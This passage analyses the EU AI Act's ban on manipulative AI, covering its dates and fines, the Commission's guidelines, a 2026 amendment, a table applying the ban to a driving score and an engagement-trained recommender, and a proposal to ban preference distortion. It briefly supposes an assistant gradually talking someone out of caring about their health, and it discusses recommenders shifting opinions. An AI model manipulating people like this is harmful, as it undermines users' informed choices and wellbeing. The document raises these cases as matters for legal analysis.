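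These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the bans in February 2025, but the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion", which operates transparently, allows free and informed consent and complies with other laws. They say personalised advertising is "not inherently manipulative", but a system that uses unpredictable, personalised rewards to encourage compulsive play exploits vulnerabilities. The Act also exempts research before a product's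 release, so developers may test manipulative techniques in the laboratory to learn how to prevent them.

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act. The amendment added two bans to Article 5, effective 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that they cover sexual images made without the person's consent and child sexual abuse material. The ban on manipulation remains in force.

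A disclosed driving score and a recommender trained on engagement would probably fare as follows:

| Condition | Disclosed driving score | Recommender trained on engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | No, the insurer states its aim and its offer | Arguable, if software found the technique and nobody chose it |
| Impairs informed decisions and so distorts behaviour | No, if drivers know what counts | Possible, but hard to prove |
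| Leads to a decision people would not otherwise have made | Yes, that is the purpose | Requires a comparison with another feed |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Unlikely, unless the score encourages dangerous gaming | Depends on the content and the viewer |

The driving score should therefore be legal under this ban, and a simple fixed formula might not count as AI. The score could still raise questions under Article 5(1)(c), which bans some kinds of social scoring, but the Future of Privacy Forum explains that the guidelines allow insurers to score risk for a clearly defined purpose and within the law. A score based on braking is easier to justify than one of the guidelines' examples of unacceptable scoring, in which an insurer uses people's spending and other financial information to decide who can have life insurance.

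A recommender doesn't break the law merely by maximising engagement. The ban would be hard to apply to the changes in political opinion on X, for instance, because the study showed no significant harm and measured opinions more than behaviour. It would apply much more clearly to a game that used random rewards to keep children playing for hours.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) responded to the European Parliament's draft of June 2023 in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. They argued that banning only AI that distorts behaviour would be inadequate, because a system could alter people's preferences now and the harmful behaviour might not follow until much later. They proposed also banning AI that purposefully and materially distorts preferences. The final text of the Act still refers only to behaviour.

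The gap is real but narrower than it seems, because the ban already covers harm that is reasonably likely but hasn't happened yet. If an assistant gradually talked someone out of caring about their health, a regulator could argue that harmful decisions were likely to follow. The proposed wording would make that argument easier. It would also cover far more than was probably intended, because Franklin and colleagues define preference very broadly. Their definition of an informed decision also requires people to understand the relevant facts and the alternatives, and to know how much the AI is influencing them. Few people who open a video app could meet that standard, even if the app did them no harm.

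Requiring large operators to run randomised audits, and to let outsiders check the results, would do more to make the present ban enforceable than adding the word "preferences" to it. Under either wording, a regulator would have to show what people would have done or wanted without the system, and the operator has the users, the alternative versions of the system and the records needed to find out.
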